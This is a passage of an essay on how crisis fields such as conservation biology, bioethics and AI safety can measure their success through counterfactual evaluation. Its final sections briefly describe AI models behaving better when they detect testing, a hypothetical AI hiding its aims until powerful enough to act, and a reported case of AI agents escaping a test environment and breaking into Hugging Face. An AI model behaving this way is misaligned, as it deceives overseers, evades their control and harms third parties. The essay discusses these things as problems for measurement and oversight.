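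The practitioner qualifies the comparison with climate change. AI has far fewer producers to regulate, but it promises benefits, such as new medical treatments, that nobody expected from fossil fuels. Climate scientists also had years to build a consensus that AI safety researchers still lack. The lessons come from experience rather than anything like a controlled test.

The advice about fear is the most tempting to follow and the easiest to misuse. Climate campaigners relied on graphs and frightening forecasts, and the practitioner thinks this left many people feeling helpless. The essay cites an Anthropic survey in which 64 percent of people worried about losing jobs to AI and only 27 percent about AI escaping human control, and it recommends starting from everyday concerns. That is good advice for a researcher who worries about jobs, but one who mainly fears losing control of AI and campaigns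 about jobs because the subject polls better would break Nelson and Vucetich's rule of transparency. Doing so would also give evidence to critics who already accuse AI safety groups of hiding their real aims.

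## How a crisis field can tell whether it is succeeding

A crisis discipline exists to reduce a particular harm. Its growth is easy to count in members, papers and courses, and so is the adoption of its ideas in laws and hospital committees. But a campaign can persuade millions of people and win a new law without preventing the harm it was about. It is much harder to find out whether the harm has become rarer than it would have been without the field.

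Conservation biology had no society or journal when Soulé defined it in 1985. By 2012 its society had more than 10,000 members, according to Kareiva and Marvier. Governments had more than doubled protected land, from about 6.5 million to more than 16 million square kilometers, and expanded protected areas at sea from under 1 million to about 8.1 million. But wildlife kept declining. The Living Planet Index, which tracks populations of mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians and fish, shows an average decline of 73 percent between 1970 and 2022.

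Many people misread that number, as Ritchie (2026), in *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations*, explains. It does not mean that 73 percent of animals or species have disappeared. Of the 35,803 populations in the index, 50 percent shrank, 43 percent grew and 7 percent were stable. The researchers who compile it take a geometric mean, which gives steep falls a lot of influence. Suppose one population falls from 100 animals to 5 and another grows from 100 to 150. The geometric mean of what remains is √(0.05 × 1.5), or about 0.27, so the average decline is 73 percent. Yet the total number of animals has fallen only from 200 to 155. (The real index also gives some populations more weight than others.)

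Successive editions of the index are hard to compare. The 2022 edition reported a decline of 69 percent, and the 2024 and 2026 editions both reported 73 percent. Most of that change came from adding new data and excluding non-native species, which shifted the whole trend line, not just its last few years.

The Red List Index measures extinction risk instead of numbers of animals. *Measuring trends in extinction risk* (Butchart, Akçakaya and colleagues, 2025) describes how each species gets between 0 points (least concern) and 5 (extinct). The index is 1 minus the group's share of the maximum possible points. A group of ten species with six of least concern, two vulnerable (2 points each), one endangered (3) and one critically endangered (4) has 11 of a possible 50 points, so its index is 0.78. If the critically endangered species improves by one category, the index rises to 0.80, and if that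 species dies out, it falls to 0.76. Assessors also correct earlier ratings when they learn more, so finding an overlooked colony does not count as a recovery.

*Past conservation efforts reveal which actions lead to positive outcomes for species* (Simkins, Sutherland and colleagues, 2025) reviewed Red List records for 67,217 animal species. Six times as many species had moved to a worse category as to a better one. Almost all of those that improved had some conservation measure in place, but so did about half of all the species in the review, presumably including many that got worse.

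None of this shows whether conservation biology has succeeded. The world's population grew from 4.8 billion in 1985 to 7 billion in 2011, and energy use per person rose by about a quarter, so biodiversity could still have declined even if conservationists did excellent work. Some species could also have recovered for reasons other than conservation, such as farmers abandoning land, while conservationists achieved very little.

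### Comparing the outcome with no action

Counterfactual evaluation is a way to separate these possibilities. A counterfactual is an estimate of what would have happened without the action being judged, and the action's impact is the difference:

impact = observed outcome − estimated outcome without the action

Suppose a pond has 1,000 newts when managers start removing the fish that eat them, and 600 ten years later. If only 300 would have survived without the managers' work, the work's impact is 300 newts, even though the pond has lost 400. If 700 would have survived, the impact is −100, and the managers should have left the pond alone. They count 600 newts in either case, and they can't tell from that count whether their work helped, because nobody can observe how many would have survived without it.

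The best way to estimate what a conservation program achieved is to compare the places it treated with similar places where nobody acted, ideally after choosing at random which to treat. This is rarely possible for a species with one population left, and few conservationists would leave half of the last birds unprotected for an experiment. *Evaluating past and future contributions of conservation programs to species recovery* describes the usual alternative. Researchers build a hypothetical scenario without the program, using population trends, status reports, models and expert judgment. This is cheaper and faster than an experiment, but it depends heavily on the experts.

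### Extinctions prevented since 1993

Bolam, Mair and colleagues (2021), in *How many bird and mammal extinctions has recent conservation action prevented?*, used expert judgment to study the period from 1993, when the main international biodiversity treaty took effect, to 2020. They started with 368 bird and 263 mammal species that were endangered or critically endangered and had fallen below 250 mature animals at some point. They removed those that faced no continuing threat or had received no help. Specialists then checked the details, which left 39 birds and 21 mammals.

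Panels of 28 people for the birds and 26 for the mammals estimated the chance that each species would have died out in the wild by 2020 if all conservation work had stopped in 1993. Panelists anonymously gave a lowest, highest and best estimate for each species, saw the group's results, discussed each species on a call and then revised their answers in private. This procedure, called the Delphi method, lets people share information while reducing the pressure to agree with a senior colleague.

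A species counted toward a cautious total if its median best estimate was at least 90 percent, and only toward a higher total if the estimate was above 50 but below 90 percent. Bolam and colleagues added nine species that had survived only in captivity for at least part of the period. They concluded that conservation had prevented 28 to 48 extinctions (21 to 32 birds and 7 to 16 mammals). Another 15 species died out or probably did, so without conservation the total would have been 43 to 63, or 2.9 to 4.2 times as many.

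The California condor shows how much the starting date matters. By 1987 biologists had caught every remaining wild condor to breed them in captivity, and by 1993 they had released only a few young birds. Those few would almost certainly have died if all work had stopped then, and the panel's median probability that conservation had prevented extinction since 1993 was at least 90 percent. For 2010 to 2020 alone, the median was 50 percent or lower. Well over 100 condors were living in the wild by 2010, and condors can live for decades, so some would probably have lasted until 2020 even if the population had no long-term future. The condor therefore counts as an extinction prevented over 27 years but not over the last ten, although people were still working to save it.

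Some extinctions counted as prevented may also only have been delayed. The vaquita, a small Mexican porpoise, is on the list even though researchers knew of only six survivors in September 2018.

All the panelists were authors of the study, and many worked for conservation organizations, so they may have overrated conservation's effects. A panel that included some skeptics would have been more convincing. The possible bias matters more for the higher total, which includes species the panelists thought only somewhat likely to have died out without conservation. But Bolam and colleagues looked only at birds and mammals close to extinction, so even the higher total leaves out plants, reptiles, fish and every species that conservation kept from getting that close.

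### What 665 trials found

*The Positive Impact of Conservation Action* (Langhammer, Bull and colleagues, 2024) covers ordinary conservation projects as well as last-minute rescues. From 1,445 papers, the team kept 186 that tracked biodiversity over time and compared a conservation measure's results with a counterfactual. Some of these papers measured several species or habitats, which gave 665 trials.

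| Biodiversity with the measure | Compared with no action | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Improved | Better | 45.4% |
| Declined | Better | 20.6% |
| Improved | Worse | 11.6% |
| Declined | Worse | 20.6% |
| No difference from inaction | Same | 1.8% |

Conservation did better than inaction in about two-thirds of the trials. The table also shows that a before-and-after comparison would have been misleading in almost a third of them. In 20.6 percent of trials, biodiversity declined but would have declined faster without conservation, and in 11.6 percent it improved but would have improved more without it.

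Some conservation measures backfired. In India, pulling up an invasive alga by hand helped it spread. In the United States, herbicides meant for invasive plants also harmed native wildflowers.

The percentages have some weaknesses. A paper that measured 20 species counts 20 times, though one well-run or badly run project may explain all 20 results. Half of the papers came from Western Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, and only five dealt with the sustainable use of species, such as limits on fishing. Langhammer and colleagues tested for publication bias and found little, but their tests could not detect projects that nobody had evaluated. Those projects may have had worse results, because a reserve that has money for years of monitoring probably also has money for guards.

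They conclude that conservation usually works and that wildlife keeps declining because there is too little conservation. The evidence fits that explanation, but it comes from places where somebody chose to act. A much larger program would have to include places where conservation is harder. Loggers kept out of one forest may also move to another.

### The 2020 biodiversity targets

In 2010 governments agreed on 20 goals for 2020, known as the Aichi targets. They fully met none and partly met six, according to *Nature* (2020), the Convention on Biological Diversity's press release on the final assessment. The targets contained 60 separate elements. Governments achieved seven, made progress on 38, and made no progress or went backward on 13. Progress on the other two was unknown.

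A target counted as "partly met" if just one of its elements was achieved, which was generous. Governments met the part of Target 11 that set a share of land and sea to protect, but not the parts about the quality of the protected areas. Boundaries are easy to draw on a map and to check, but a park without guards adds as much to the total as a well-run park of the same size. Langhammer and colleagues had enough trials to show a clear benefit for four types of measure. Of these, protected areas had the smallest average effect and controlling invasive species had the largest.

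Missing a target doesn't show that the work toward it failed. Target 12 called for an end to extinctions of known threatened species. One bird is known or strongly suspected to have died out after 2010, and Bolam and colleagues estimated that between 11 and 25 other birds and mammals would have gone extinct without conservation work. A single extinction was enough to miss the target, however many species conservationists saved. Biologists may still discover other extinctions from that decade, because they often take years to confirm that a species has died out.

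### Soulé and Kareiva on what conservation is for

All these calculations assume that people agree on what they want more of. In 2012 Kareiva and Marvier proposed that conservationists try to maximize biodiversity and human well-being together. They argued that no part of the planet is free of human influence and that creating parks had unjustly driven people from their homes. They also thought conservationists underestimated nature's ability to recover. After people cleared nearly all the forest in Puerto Rico, for example, most of its forest birds survived in coffee plantations until the trees grew back.

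Kareiva had come to this view partly in a courtroom, according to *The Battle for the Soul of Conservation Science* in *Issues in Science and Technology*. In the early 1990s he testified for limits on logging to protect the spotted owl, while loggers sat at the back with their children and held signs that read "You care more about owls than my children."

Soulé (2013), in *The “New Conservation”*, replied that a movement with such a humanitarian goal did not deserve to be called conservation. Among other things, he objected that its supporters intended to judge their success largely by the movement's relevance to people, including city dwellers. He saw no evidence that people treat nature better as they get richer. They consume more, and rich countries may protect their own forests at the expense of forests elsewhere. He also feared that reserves designed for people would exclude lions, wolves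 and crocodiles, which help keep ecosystems diverse. He thought donors to conservation groups expected their money to go to wild creatures.

Soulé was mainly attacking a 2011 essay that Kareiva and Marvier had written with Robert Lalasz, which proposed helping the natural systems that benefit the most people instead of protecting biodiversity for its own sake. Kareiva and Marvier's 2012 article was milder and kept both goals. So the two sides were closer than they seemed, but they would still have judged some projects differently.

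Suppose a conservation group helps a village plant coffee under the trees of a forest. Incomes rise by a third and most of the birds stay, but the jaguars disappear. Soulé would probably call this a failure, while Kareiva and Marvier would have to weigh the higher incomes against the loss of the jaguars. A counterfactual can help estimate how many jaguars would have remained and what the villagers would have earned without the project, but not how much income would justify losing a jaguar. In *What is the future of conservation?*, Doak, Bakker and colleagues (2014) criticized the new approach for resting on ethical assumptions rather than data. That is true, but Soulé's goal also rested on ethical assumptions, as he acknowledged in 1985.

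The dispute turned personal. In 2013 Soulé, E. O. Wilson and others wrote to the president of The Nature Conservancy, calling the views of its chief scientist, Kareiva, "wrongheaded, counterproductive, and ethically dubious". Stuart Pimm, Soulé's friend, compared Kareiva in a journal article to a prostitute working for industry. In November 2014 more than 200 scientists signed an appeal in *Nature*, welcoming both reasons for protecting the natural world and warning that the fight was holding back funding and progress. Issues in Science and Technology gives no figures for lost funding, so it is hard to know how much damage the dispute did. The appeal may have made it easier for the two camps to work together, but it didn't include a way to judge the coffee project.

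Kareiva also said that in thirty years as a journal editor he had seen reviewers accept bad news without question and attack good news. He remembered reviewers harshly criticizing a paper that contradicted the belief that certain warblers were declining, because they worried it would weaken the case against deforestation. This is one man's recollection, but if he is right, the bias also affects counterfactuals. An expert who has read too many gloomy papers will overestimate how many species would have gone extinct without conservation, and so will give conservation too much credit.

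### Why bioethicists could count committees but not harms

Bioethics has nothing like the Red List. Its spread is easy to document, because researchers can count the hospitals that have ethics committees and the medical schools that require an ethics course. But when a committee persuades a surgeon not to operate on a patient who doesn't want surgery, the harm avoided doesn't appear in any statistic. Researchers also have no comparison group for measuring the effect of review boards.

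Bioethicists also had no single outcome to measure. If a patient refuses a blood transfusion and dies, a hospital that respected the refusal has honored the patient's autonomy but has failed to provide a benefit it could have given. Someone who looked only at death rates would count this as a failure. Researchers could measure something narrower, such as how many people in a drug trial can explain its risks after signing the consent form, and could test two versions of the form on randomly chosen groups. That would show whether people understood what they had agreed to, but not whether fewer of them came to harm.

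*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, warns that organizations may carry out the routines of risk management as an end in themselves. Counting committees can also hide this problem, because a committee that meets every month and never changes a decision looks the same in a survey as one that prevents serious mistakes.

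### How many people work on AI safety

By one estimate, AI safety had the equivalent of 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, an increase of about 40 percent a year. Technical researchers made up 300 of the 2022 total and 600 of the 2025 total. The 2025 figure came from searching for relevant organizations, partly with an AI research tool, and using their websites to estimate how many people at each worked on AI safety. The resulting lists included 70 technical organizations, two of which had closed, and 45 that worked on subjects such as policy and advocacy.

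Readers soon found that the lists left out many Chinese groups, as well as university researchers who work on AI safety without calling it that. A member of one university center thought it had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed. An employee of another, listed with 25 people, said that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

The estimate also included only 25 people at OpenAI. Olson's 2026 count of safety staff at four labs, the closest thing to an update, found about 200 there. Hiring or a broader definition of safety work may explain some of the difference, but the difference is large for a field with an estimated 1,100 workers. The field has clearly grown, as the rising number of conference papers also suggests, but the exact growth rate is unreliable.

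Even a perfect count of the people working on AI safety would measure only effort. Conservation biology gained thousands of researchers while wildlife declined. To judge whether AI safety is achieving its purpose, we need to measure harm or danger.

### Incidents, tests and safeguards

Incident reports, which California now requires from the largest frontier developers, come closest to measuring actual harm. But the number of reports depends on how much people use AI and how carefully companies look for incidents. Suppose companies report 10 incidents one year and 20 the next, while their AI agents do four times as much work. The rate of reported incidents per task has halved, even though the total has doubled. A company may also report the fewest incidents because it barely monitors its models.

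Independent tests can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt. Kroll and colleagues consider good test results necessary but not sufficient for safety, because accidents can happen even when every part of a system works as designed. In their example, Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem on the 737 MAX was safe because it had performed well on a military tanker. The MAX version differed in important ways that nobody had explained to the pilots, and fatal accidents followed. Likewise, a model that passes a test on its own may cause harm once a customer connects it to email and a bank account. It may also behave better if it detects that it is being tested.

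Safeguards are the easiest of these to count, but a published safety framework, like a park boundary on a map, may not protect anything. Measuring what a safeguard does is more useful, and AI researchers have an advantage over conservationists here because a model, unlike a pond, can be copied. Researchers can run the same model on the same tasks with and without a monitoring system. If 200 of 1,000 planted attacks succeed without the monitor and 50 succeed with it, the monitor has stopped 150. Real attackers may try something the researchers didn't think of, but this test still gives a better estimate of what would have happened without the monitor than a panel's guess.

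Working out how much credit the field deserves is harder. If a company would have built the same monitor six months later anyway, the researchers who proposed it contributed six months of protection. Their impact could even be negative if the monitor made the company confident enough to release a dangerous model it would otherwise have withheld.

People also disagree about which outcomes to count, much as Soulé and Kareiva did. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that AI is a disaster in itself. They object to focusing on hypothetical future systems and would rather study how existing systems cause harm in use. One of their examples is a program that used patients' past medical costs to decide who needed extra care. It underestimated how sick Black patients were because less money had been spent on their care. A researcher who cares only about losing control of AI would not count this failure,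 even though it hurt people.

### Judging a field whose worst case may never happen

Conservationists could compare the extinctions they thought they had prevented with 15 that did occur. AI safety researchers have no such record of catastrophes, and they can learn little from a period without one. Suppose someone thinks the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe is equally likely to be 5 percent or 1 percent. If it is 5 percent, the chance of five years without a catastrophe is 0.95^5, or 77 percent. If it is 1 percent, the chance is 0.99^5, or 95 percent. After five years without a catastrophe, the probability that the higher figure is right falls only from 50 to 45 percent.

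Near misses happen more often than catastrophes, so they can provide more information. Safety engineers distinguish losses, such as a plane crash, from hazards, the conditions that can lead to one. An AI agent that escapes from a test environment, as OpenAI's agents did before they broke into Hugging Face, is a hazard in this sense even if it does no damage. Suppose the 5 percent view predicts an average of ten serious near misses a year and the 1 percent view predicts two. If near misses occur independently of one another and there are three in the first year, the probability that the 5 percent view is right falls from 50 to about 4 percent, a far larger change than five years without a catastrophe would produce.

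Tracking near misses works only if companies report them fully and if they are a good guide to catastrophe. They might not be, because an AI system that hid its aims until it was powerful enough to act on them would cause few near misses beforehand. The record could then look excellent just before control failed. Researchers who fear that kind of system have to test for it directly.

A panel like the one Bolam and colleagues used would be more useful for studying specific incidents than for estimating how many AI catastrophes the field has prevented, because its members would have no past cases to guide that estimate. For example, engineers, outside security experts and skeptics of AI safety could each estimate the chance that a proposed monitoring rule would have stopped the break-in at Hugging Face, then compare their reasons and revise their answers.

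Outsiders can also judge how a company makes decisions without waiting to see whether a disaster follows. They could ask whether a failed test has ever delayed a release, and what happened when employees raised concerns. If OpenAI's executives dismissed two employees' warning about monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in, as reported, the decision was poor given what they knew at the time, and it would have been just as poor if the agents had never escaped.
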